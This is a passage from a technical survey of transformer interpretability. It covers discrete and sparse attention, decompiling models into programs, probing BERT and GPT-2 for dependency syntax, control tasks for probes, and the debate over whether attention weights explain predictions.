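A channel that is 1 for half of all tokens and 0 for the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A channel stuck at 0 also has no penalty and is easier to learn. In one model, only 2% of feedforward inputs (the As and Bs) were selective, and predictions got worse. Oskin added a second penalty on any channel whose variance fell below 0.003 and let each unit learn how much to rely on its logical form. The share of selective inputs then rose to 78% in the feedforward layers, and the share of selective attention channels rose to 50%.

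These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the new penalty uses the same variance threshold as the test. Many channels settle just above it, and Oskin warns that the count can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. Far fewer units had a meaning Oskin could name, with only 38.7% of feedforward units promoting a recognisable category of words.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, September 2026) reports a causal test that compares two lists of tokens for each unit: those that should activate it most strongly, judging by its weights, and those that do so when substituted into real text. For a standard model, the two lists agreed 58.9% better than chance on the eight strongest tokens, but worse than chance on the top 256. For units with explicit logic, agreement was 78.8% on the top eight and 82.8% on the top 256. A plain sigmoid unit with no logic scored practically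 the same, at 78.0% and 82.4%.

The improvement therefore came from a simpler property, that a sigmoid always rises and so keeps the tokens in order of their scores. GELU, the activation function in the standard model, falls before it rises, so a token with a higher score can activate a unit less. Predictions were about equally good in all three designs, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.8 in the runs that trained successfully.

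Oskin also trained the standard model from eight random starts, and three of the runs had clearly worse perplexity. On a related version of the readability test, those three models scored 41–49%, while the others scored 34–38%. The three also represented less variety in their early layers, so a model can score well on readability partly because it represents less.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

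Getting a program may not require building a discrete model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started from small transformers with ordinary soft attention and rewrote each one as an equivalent program in a version of RASP that keeps the softmax. Such a program is exponentially long, so they removed every part that made little difference to the output and accepted the result if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short programs, including the same copying procedure as in "b3c4a3c", when the models also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The method failed for models that did not. Finding a short program may therefore depend more on whether the model has learned a general procedure than on whether its attention is hard.

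*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write Python functions that predict, from the text alone, where an attention head attends. Fewer than 1,000 functions covered the heads of GPT-2 and two models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these functions raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case. However, the functions reproduce only the attention patterns, and the heads still pass information between tokens as vectors of numbers with no assigned meaning.

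## The case for leaving attention soft and probing it

The methods described so far make links readable by changing how the model works, which causes two problems. Transformer Programs did worse than ordinary transformers on most tasks, and we can learn little about the original GPT-2 from the pruned model's graph. Leaving attention soft avoids both problems because the model's weights stay the same. It predicts exactly as well as before, and anyone with the weights can study it, even if someone else trained it years ago.

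A model with soft attention can also be searched for several kinds of structure. A built-in parser commits the model in advance to one kind of tree, which can't represent the link between a pronoun and the person it refers to. Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT that picks out a correct earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

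### Heads that are already sharp

Soft attention can also come close to a discrete choice without being forced to. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, points out that the output of functions such as the sigmoid varies smoothly for inputs near zero and is almost exactly 1 or 0 for large positive or negative inputs. A network can learn to use either range.

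Boleda expects language models to use both discrete and graded representations, because language needs both. A rule requires "is" rather than "are" after "a student", but either is acceptable after "a group of students", and no rule separates "fast" from "swift". On this view, training already produces sharp links where they help, and forcing every link to be discrete would remove the graded links that the model needs elsewhere.

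One of Boleda's examples is a BERT head that specialises in possessives. In a sentence about a company and "its" manufacturing plant, nearly all of the head's attention from "its" goes to "plant", although five tokens separate them. Clark and colleagues had found that this head picks the right word for 80.5% of possessives, against 47.7% for always picking the word at the best fixed offset.

Boleda's definition of near-discrete behaviour requires a small part of the network to be causally involved in handling one piece of linguistic information, so a sharp line in an attention map is not enough. The best example in the paper is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in ordinary, unpruned GPT-2 in 2023. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others suppress attention to it, and a third group copies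 the remaining name. However, the circuit moves names between clauses, so it is not evidence that the model builds a dependency tree.

### The most attended word

The simplest way to read an attention head is to take, for each word, the other word with the largest weight. BERT splits some words into pieces, so Clark and colleagues first add up the weights going to the pieces of a word and average the weights coming from them. They studied the smaller BERT, while Htut and colleagues studied the larger one, which has 384 heads, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text.

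The table gives the percentage of links that the best head for each relation gets right, with the best fixed offset in brackets.

| Relation | Smaller BERT (Clark) | Larger BERT (Htut) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 (51.7) | 96.3 (56.7) |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 (40.0) | 86.4 (40.5) |
| Auxiliary and verb | 81.1 (71.5) | 81.0 (55.5) |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 (68.3) | 84.0 (78.7) |
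| Subject and verb | 58.5 (45.5) | 60.7 (40.4) |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 (40.2) | 62.6 (57.6) |

In both columns, scores for determiners and objects exceed their baselines by far more than scores for adjectives and adverbs do, even though the columns are based on different texts and annotation schemes and only Htut's scores don't count direction. RoBERTa scored lower than BERT on most relations, with 69.3% for objects and 74.4% for determiners.

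This procedure trains nothing, but the analyst needs annotated sentences to identify which head to read. With 384 heads to choose from, one might match a relation by luck. In Htut and colleagues' copy of BERT with random weights, however, the best head chosen in the same way never exceeded 22.2% on any of the 15 relations they list, so selection alone can't explain a score of 86.4%.

A more serious limit is that the scores are computed with the relation already known. The object head finds the verb for most objects, but someone parsing a new sentence has to know which words are objects before using that head. Clark and colleagues therefore combined the heads. Their simplest probe scores a possible link by multiplying its attention weight in each of the 144 maps, in both directions, by a learned number and adding the results. The probe has only 288 learned numbers, far too few to store a treebank,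 yet its UAS is 61, compared with 34.5 for the best single head.

If those numbers can depend on the two words, so that "the" and "cat" give more weight to the determiner head, the probe reaches the UAS of 77 mentioned earlier. A small network that sees the words and the distance between them, but no attention, reaches 58. The word-sensitive probe reaches 30 on a BERT whose layers have random weights. Most of the 19 points between 58 and 77 probably come from what BERT learned in training, although the two probes also differ in other ways.

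### Attention to idle tokens

In BERT's middle layers, over half of the attention goes to the separator token. This token occurs twice in a typical 128-token text, so it would get only about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly. Early layers attend heavily to the marker that opens the text, and the last layers to full stops and commas. GPT-2 similarly concentrates attention on its first token.

Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. The object head fits this explanation, since objects attend to their verbs there, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the separator might collect a summary of the text for other heads to use. If it did, heads at the separator's own position should attend broadly over the words, but over 90% of their attention goes to the two separators.

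This makes the most attended word misleading. Suppose that at some adverb a head gives the separator a weight of 0.94 and three words 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Both teams leave the markers out of the comparison, so they would choose the word with 0.03 and count it as much as a link with a weight of 0.9. According to Clark and colleagues, ignoring the markers makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads, but those accuracies cover one relation at a time. The problem is greater when a whole parse is read from one head, because the procedure must then choose a link for every word, including those where the head puts nearly all its weight on the markers.

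Weight on the separator suggests that the head has found no link. An analyst could use this by accepting only links above some threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold. The gated heads in Draye's pruned models need no threshold because they can leave every edge closed.

### From scores to a tree

Picking the top word for each row separately can also produce something that isn't a tree. Take "dogs chase cats", and suppose a head scores the possible head words as follows, with ROOT standing for "this word is the root":

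| Word | ROOT | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.1 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| chase | 0.4 | 0.5 | – | 0.1 |
| cats | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |

The highest scores attach "dogs" to "chase", "chase" to "dogs" and "cats" to "chase". Two of the three attachments are correct, but "dogs" and "chase" depend on each other and the sentence has no root.

Spanning-tree decoding instead finds the tree with the highest total. The usual method, the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, starts from the same top choices, finds the loop and breaks it with the change that lowers the total least. Moving "chase" from "dogs" to ROOT lowers the total by 0.1, from 1.9 to 1.8, while moving "dogs" from "chase" to ROOT would lower it by 0.6. The algorithm makes the first change, and all three attachments are now correct. No other tree totals more than 1.3.

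The scores favoured the wrong head word for "chase", and the analyst's requirement that the answer be a tree corrected the error. When the scores are poor, the same requirement can replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it did for UDGN, whose evaluation score fell by almost three points after decoding.

Htut and colleagues also took the root from the annotated parse, because a BERT attention map has no column for ROOT, and built the tree outwards from it. In the example, the annotation would identify "chase" as the root. The top choices for "dogs" and "cats" were already right, so the whole improvement would come from the annotation.

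Even with this help, the best trees from any head were only slightly better than a rule that links every word to its neighbour, though much better than trees from the random copy of BERT. Htut and colleagues conclude that BERT has specialist heads for particular relations but no generalist head that parses whole sentences. The procedure also affected how the models compared. On the four relations they plotted, RoBERTa did worst when they took the top word and best when they decoded trees.

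### Distances between hidden states

Attention maps may be the wrong place to look for a whole tree. By the middle layers, each hidden state has gathered information from many heads, so the hidden states could encode a parse even if no single map contains it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested this idea with a procedure that does not use attention maps.

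A tree can be described by the distances between its words, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence. These distances determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

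A hidden state also has to encode meaning, spelling and much else, so distances between whole hidden states may have little to do with syntax. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that keeps only some directions in the space:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts B to reduce the average gap between these values and the distances in annotated parses, taken over all pairs of words.

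Squaring the distance lets vectors represent trees exactly. In "dogs chase cats", the tree distances are 1 from "dogs" to "chase", 1 from "chase" to "cats" and 2 from "dogs" to "cats". If "chase" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1), the squared distances are also 1, 1 and 2, by Pythagoras. Giving each further link its own perpendicular direction extends this to any tree. Unsquared distances can't represent every tree. If a verb had three dependents at distance 1, each pair of dependents would be at distance 2 and so would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points.

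To parse a new sentence, the analyst computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here the tree keeps the two links of length 1 and drops the one of length 2. A second matrix, trained to predict how far each word is from the root, gives the links their direction.

Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for BERT and for ELMo, a slightly older model built from recurrent networks, but not for their baselines. Clark and colleagues quote a score of 80 for BERT on the undirected version of UAS, close to the 77 they got from attention maps, although their own score takes direction into account. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later version of the method, the Polar Probe, that also recovers direction and grammatical labels.

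The probe relies on human parses more than the other two procedures do, because it learns every entry of B from them. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a matrix with 64 rows. For the smaller BERT, whose hidden states have 768 entries, such a matrix would have 49,152 trained weights, compared with 288 for the simplest attention probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, accepts that a successful probe shows that a model encodes syntax in a form the probe can extract, which is a narrower claim than saying the model has learned syntax.

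In a small test in the same post, the probe keeps a singular subject and its verb close together even as more plural nouns come between them. Some of the trees still attach "the" to a verb, a mistake no ordinary parser would make.

### Random labels as a control

A probe trained on parses is a kind of parser. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) says the two differ mainly in what the researcher intends to use them for. A successful probe may therefore have found the parse in the hidden states, or it may have learned the grammar from its own training data.

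*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these possibilities by giving probes a second task that has no linguistic structure. Each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "cats" is assigned "first", it attaches to the first word of every sentence in which it occurs. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's behaviour. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real dependencies minus its accuracy on the random task.

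They ran the test on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real dependencies | Random task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix, while the others are small neural networks. Dropout randomly blanks out some inputs during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. With its default settings, the network with one hidden layer learned the random behaviours slightly better than English dependencies, so its score of 92.3% is very weak evidence about ELMo.

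Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors, which contain no information about context, through an untrained network. A bilinear probe on the output got 79.9% of dependencies right, compared with 89.7% for ELMo's first layer, so most of the accuracy was available without any learned knowledge of context. The selectivity scores were further apart, at −4.3 for the untrained network and 6.7 for ELMo's first layer.

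These results mean that a high probe score needs to be compared with a control. They don't refute the structural probe, which Hewitt and Liang did not test. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes for selectivity as well as accuracy, which usually favours simple ones, but a simple probe can miss information. Even after they tuned every probe for selectivity, the network with two hidden layers found 92.8% of dependencies and the bilinear probe found 91.0%, so some of ELMo's syntax may not be available to a bilinear function.

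*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another reply. It replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe or train the probe. Memorising thousands of arbitrary behaviours takes many bits even when the final accuracy is high, so this measure reveals memorisation without any tuning for selectivity.

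*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the logic of the control. It obtains parts of speech by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier. On a version of the task that assigns each word a random tag, this method was right 74.48% of the time, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The control assumes that hidden states can't contain the answers to a random task, but the random tag depends only on the word's identity, which hidden states usually reveal. A high control score may therefore partly reflect the representation rather than the probe.

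Controls can also target other shortcuts, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which is not about syntax, probes two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for hidden states that help them solve a task. Because position alone predicts much of the answer, one of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat that control. For dependency probes, a comparable control would shuffle labels among pairs of words the same distance apart, since distance predicts many dependencies.

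### Beyond BERT

Nearly all the results above come from BERT and its variants. These models also account for 58% of the results in Graichen and colleagues' review of work up to July 2025, with BERT alone accounting for 30%. Of the articles reviewed, 69% study only English, and only 13% compare models that read in both directions with models that predict from left to right, as most current language models do.

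The review finds broad support for probing. Studies that compare layers most often locate syntax in the middle ones. But probes succeed about equally often on every kind of grammatical phenomenon, while the models themselves distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much more accurately for some kinds than for others. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign that successful probing does not reliably measure how well a model uses its syntax. They also suspect that journals and conferences favour positive results. Probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

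*Derivational Probing* (2025) uses the structural probe to test both whether a parse is present and at which layers it forms. It trains a probe at each layer, on a weighted average of the hidden states up to that layer, and records how much each layer improves the score. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements. If the score rises from 40 to 60 at layer 1 and to 80 at layer 2, then stops rising, the expected layer is 1.5.

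In both sizes of BERT, links inside small phrases such as "the concert" had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its dependents. BERT seems to build phrases first and then join them. In the small and medium versions of GPT-2, both kinds of link emerged at about the same depth. The evidence comes from 50,000 single-clause English sentences. The reference parses came from spaCy, an automatic parser, so the probes also learned its errors.

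The paper also links errors in verb agreement to when the sentence's main structure forms. BERT-base made more of these errors when the probe showed the structure forming early, and BERT-large made more when it formed late. However, out of 1,000 test pairs, BERT-base got only 16 wrong and BERT-large 17, which is too few to establish that there is a best time for the structure to form.

An analyst can also get trees from hidden states without annotation. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, all much larger than BERT. At each layer, it links every token to the earlier token whose hidden state is nearest. Because all links point backwards, loops can't occur, and choosing the nearest earlier token for each position is enough to give the best tree.

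StructLens then measured how often connected pieces of the tree cover an unbroken stretch of text. This happened most in the middle layers and less when the words were shuffled. In OLMo 2, small stretches appeared early in training and larger ones later. These results, obtained without labels from linguists, show that the models organise neighbouring tokens into groups. But the trees can't serve as dependency parses, because each word can link only to an earlier one. In "the small cats", both "the" and "small" should attach to "cats", but StructLens can't make either link because "cats" comes last.

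Researchers still study attention itself in left-to-right models. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models on English Wikipedia and looked for the heads that attend most to function words such as "the", "of" and "is". A few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of this attention, and this pattern appeared in all three training runs. When the team scrambled the function words in the training text so that they no longer predicted the structure around them, attention to them became diffuse.

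They also deleted function words from the test sentences, which made the models significantly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Blocking attention to and from those words had a smaller effect, which varied more between runs. The specialised heads show which words the model attends to, but they do not supply a parse, because attending to "the" is not the same as linking it to its noun.

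Similar interventions are possible in existing models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it identified the 1% of hidden-state entries that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these entries to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared many of the same entries.

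This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the models use what the analysts found. It also required no change to how the models were trained. However, it locates the entries that matter for a phenomenon without showing which words they connect. The effect ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek, where removing the selected entries made no consistent difference.

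## The case against reading attention as explanation

Work on sparse models and work on attention probes both treat a weight on position j as a weight on the word at j. Sceptics object that the weight applies to the hidden state at j, which may hold information from many words. Even a map with a single nonzero weight therefore does not necessarily show which words mattered.

Consider a classifier that judges film reviews, and the sentence "The plot is not good". The model computes a hidden state hⱼ for each word, combines them into c = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ, and predicts a label from c. If we hold the attention weights fixed, a small change to xᵢ, the vector for word i, affects c by

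∂c/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

The weight αᵢ is a good guide to how important word i is only if each hidden state depends mainly on its own word. Suppose all the attention goes to "good", but the hidden state at that position depends 40% on "good", 40% on "not" and 20% on the other three words. The attention map then shows a single link, to the positive word "good", even though the negative label depends on "not", which has a weight of zero.

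### The 2019 exchange

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas mainly on biLSTMs with one attention layer, trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

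Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for the biLSTM, so the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For a simpler model, whose hidden states each depended on a single word, τ was about 0.65. The gap was wider on newsgroup posts, where τ was about 0.1 for the biLSTM and 0.65 for the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is low because each biLSTM hidden state mixes information from several words, and this comparison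 is good evidence for that.

They then kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. In one negative review, most of the attention went to "waste". Weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights almost as different as two sets can be. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction. Mixing would explain this pattern, because when many hidden states hold the same evidence, the prediction depends little on which of them get the most weight.

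Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no model had produced the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text after training. A two-label classifier also reduces a whole review (179 tokens on average in IMDb) to a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same answer, and finding a second explanation does not make the original one false.

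They also questioned some of the datasets, arguing that attention is not an explanation if the model doesn't need it. Giving every word equal weight barely lowered F1 on two news-related tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, though the results were less dramatic than the search for separate weights had suggested. One IMDb model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, while its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

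In their last experiment, they imposed attention weights from trained models on a small network that processes each word separately. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original biLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
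| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to a network with no access to context, so they contain some information about which words matter. On the two film datasets, the alternative weights were much worse than equal weights, even though the models that produced them predicted well. Those models had probably moved the useful information into the hidden states of other words.

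Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such models should worry anyone who wants the single faithful explanation of a prediction, but they maintain that attention can still give a plausible explanation. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the dispute is unlikely to end soon. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey that now covers papers up to 2025, still describes it as a debate.

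### Sparse weights on mixed hidden states

Jain and Wallace hoped that hard or sparse attention would explain predictions better, since it restricts the prediction to a few selected inputs. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* on three classification tasks: IMDb, SST and newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. Their models used a biLSTM or a small transformer to compute hidden states, then combined them in a final attention layer. For that layer, they compared softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity.

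Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, introduced sparsegen. In its simplest form it is

sparsegen(s) = argmin ‖p − s‖² − λ‖p‖², over all p in the simplex

with λ below 1. The second term rewards uneven weights when λ is positive. The result is the same as applying sparsemax to s/(1 − λ), so a larger λ stretches the gaps between scores. For "letters", "desk" and "on", with the earlier scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the weights are:

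| λ | "letters" | "desk" | "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 0 (sparsemax) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Meister and colleagues first asked whether each hidden state depends mainly on one input word. They used gradients to measure how much each word influences a hidden state, then calculated the entropy of that influence across words and divided it by the maximum possible entropy. A value of 0 means one word has all the influence, and 1 means every word has an equal share.

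| Encoder and attention | IMDb | Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For a review of 179 tokens, a normalized entropy of 0.71 corresponds to an even spread over about 40 tokens. A sparse attention map over such hidden states would still select blends of about 40 tokens. Sparsemax hardly changed the entropy for the biLSTM on IMDb and lowered it a little elsewhere. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity may even encourage mixing, but average entropy fell with sparsemax in five of the six cases. The small effect isn't surprising, because the encoder has already mixed the words before the final layer selects among the hidden states.

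They then repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with the importance of input words. On IMDb, the correlation fell as λ rose. Replacing softmax with sparsemax lowered the correlation with gradients from 0.67 to 0.44 for the transformer and from 0.36 to 0.31 for the biLSTM. Results on the other datasets were less consistent. For the biLSTM on SST, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

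Part of the fall on IMDb may come from the measure. Meister and colleagues used τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, and sparse attention ties most words by giving them zero weight. If attention keeps 13 words out of 179 and no two words are equally important, τ-b can't exceed about 0.37, even when those 13 are exactly the most important words in the right order. If attention keeps a single word, the maximum is about 0.11. τ-b is therefore likely to fall somewhat as attention gets sparser, even if attention keeps the most important words.

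### A contradiction in the published version

Meister and colleagues also asked whether sparse attention makes the prediction depend on fewer input words. They calculated the entropy of the words' importance to the final output and found it high at every level of sparsity. They then state that this entropy increases as attention gets sparser, and cite its correlations with λ:

| Encoder | IMDb | Newsgroups | SST |
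|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

These numbers imply the opposite. Meister and colleagues write that a larger λ encourages more sparsity, which also follows from the formula. A negative correlation with λ therefore means that entropy falls as sparsity rises, so importance becomes concentrated on fewer words. One sentence in Laha's paper reverses the limits of λ, giving uniform weights as λ approaches 1, but the paper's formula and a later passage have them right.

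The paper doesn't give enough information to locate the error. If the table is correct, sparse attention did narrow the set of influential words, though not to a small one. If the experiments used λ with the opposite sign, the sentence could be true, but the IMDb plot of correlation against λ would also be reversed. Either way, the published result can't support the claim that sparsity spreads influence over more words. The comparisons between softmax and sparsemax don't involve λ, so the evidence that hidden states stay mixed is unaffected.

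### Replies on behalf of sparsity

All of Meister's tasks were classification. Classifying a film review takes one overall judgement, and dozens of hidden states can each hold a rough version of it. Choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on one specific fact about one noun, so a language model may be more likely to keep information in a particular place. Nobody in this exchange tested that. Wiegreffe and Pinter had also dropped the hockey and baseball posts as unsuitable and called SST borderline, which leaves IMDb as the only one of Meister's datasets on which attention clearly mattered. But language models usually have many more layers than Meister's encoders, and each layer can mix information from different words further.

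Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either, as do Meister and colleagues. Deleting a word, for example, can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. But on nearly every dataset Jain and Wallace tried, the two measures agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a biLSTM's attention.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, judged explanations by whether they communicate a classifier's decision. A recurrent classifier labels a text, and an explainer passes on a few words from the text. A much simpler classifier then predicts the first classifier's label from those words, without their order. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it also receives the whole second sentence. The table shows how often the two labels matched when the explainer passed on a fixed number of words, between 4 and 10.

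| Dataset | Random words | Highest gradients | Highest softmax weights | Highest sparsemax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 69.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| IMDb | 67.3 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
| AG News | 92.4 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| Yelp | 58.3 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 |
| SNLI | 75.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 82.9 |

Softmax attention chose more informative words than gradients did on all five datasets, and sparsemax did so on every dataset except AG News, which counts against treating gradients as the standard. Sparsemax beat softmax on four of the five datasets, but by more than two points only on SNLI. This comparison is imprecise because the sparsemax weights come from a separately trained classifier, and Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only for the same classifier. Sparsemax also had no advantage with human readers. Given four words from the first sentence of an SNLI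 pair, people recovered the label 72.0% of the time with softmax and 68.3% with sparsemax. On IMDb the two were practically equal.

Treviso and Martins regard success in this game as a sign of plausibility. They add that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because the classifier selects the words as part of its computation. That doesn't follow with a recurrent encoder, because a word with zero weight can still affect the prediction through its neighbour's hidden state, as "not" did through "good".

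### Attention without mixing

In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) tested attention on pictures, with no mixing between them before the weights were applied. Their model received nine small pictures at a time. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the model had to name which. The other eight showed irrelevant things. One network scored each picture separately to set its weight, and another classified the weighted average. Each weight therefore referred to a single picture, and there was one correct picture to attend to, although it was not labelled in training.

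| Attention | Correct label | Highest score on the relevant picture |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% |

With softmax, the model attended to the wrong place a fifth of the time and still got nearly every label right. Pandey and colleagues use simple artificial data to show how this can happen. A scoring network may learn to rank two of the three classes above the background and the third below it. An average consisting mostly of background then signals the third class. One such model had perfect accuracy but ranked the relevant item highest only about 67% of the time. Attention can therefore mislead for reasons other than mixed hidden states.

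Hard attention found the relevant picture more often than softmax but was about three points less accurate, while sparsemax did better on both measures. But when the model averaged features from a hidden layer instead of the raw pictures, sparsemax was slightly worse than softmax at finding the relevant picture (85.5% against 86.2%), and hard attention's accuracy dropped to 74.5%.

On a second, artificial dataset, a classifier with hard attention reportedly labelled 97.3% of examples correctly but selected the relevant item only 12.1% of the time, about as often as a random guess among nine. These figures are hard to reconcile because a classifier that receives one irrelevant item has almost no information about the label. One of the figures may therefore not measure what it is supposed to.

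### Input words and hidden states

The sceptics' argument rules out reading the importance of input words directly from attention weights, whether soft or sparse. Saliency methods are a better option, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues, because they estimate each input's effect on the output, including effects that pass through other words' hidden states.

Links between hidden states are a different matter. If f is the model's output and the weights are again held fixed, then

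∂f/∂hⱼ = αⱼ ∂f/∂c

so the gradient for each hidden state is proportional to its attention weight. Meister's results fit this. For the biLSTM on IMDb, the correlation between attention and the gradient-based importance of hidden states was 0.77 with softmax and 0.98 with sparsemax. They conclude that sparse attention may pick out the influential hidden states, even though it doesn't lead back to a small set of words.

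Much of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, so removing hidden states is a harder test. When Meister and colleagues removed them one at a time from the transformer on IMDb, the effects correlated with attention at only 0.10 with softmax and 0.19 with sparsemax. A large weight on a hidden state therefore does not prove that the model needs it. A weight of exactly zero is more informative, because it means that the head takes nothing from the hidden state at that position.

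The sparse gates that Draye and colleagues used to get smaller circuits can therefore show which positions read from which. Each position stands for a single token in a transformer's first layer, but in later layers the hidden state at "cabinet" may carry the plural number of "keys", so one has to check what a hidden state contains before calling an edge a link between two words.

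## Whether induced structures match human parses and recur across training runs

For a model's links to count as a sentence's syntax, they should resemble an analysis that linguists recognise. They should also recur when researchers retrain the model from a different random start, since English doesn't change between runs. UAS and F1 can measure both properties; for recurrence, researchers treat one run's output as the reference parse for another. Neither test is enough alone. For example, a rule that attaches every word to the next one produces the same links every time without capturing any grammar.

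### Trivial trees and unstable trees

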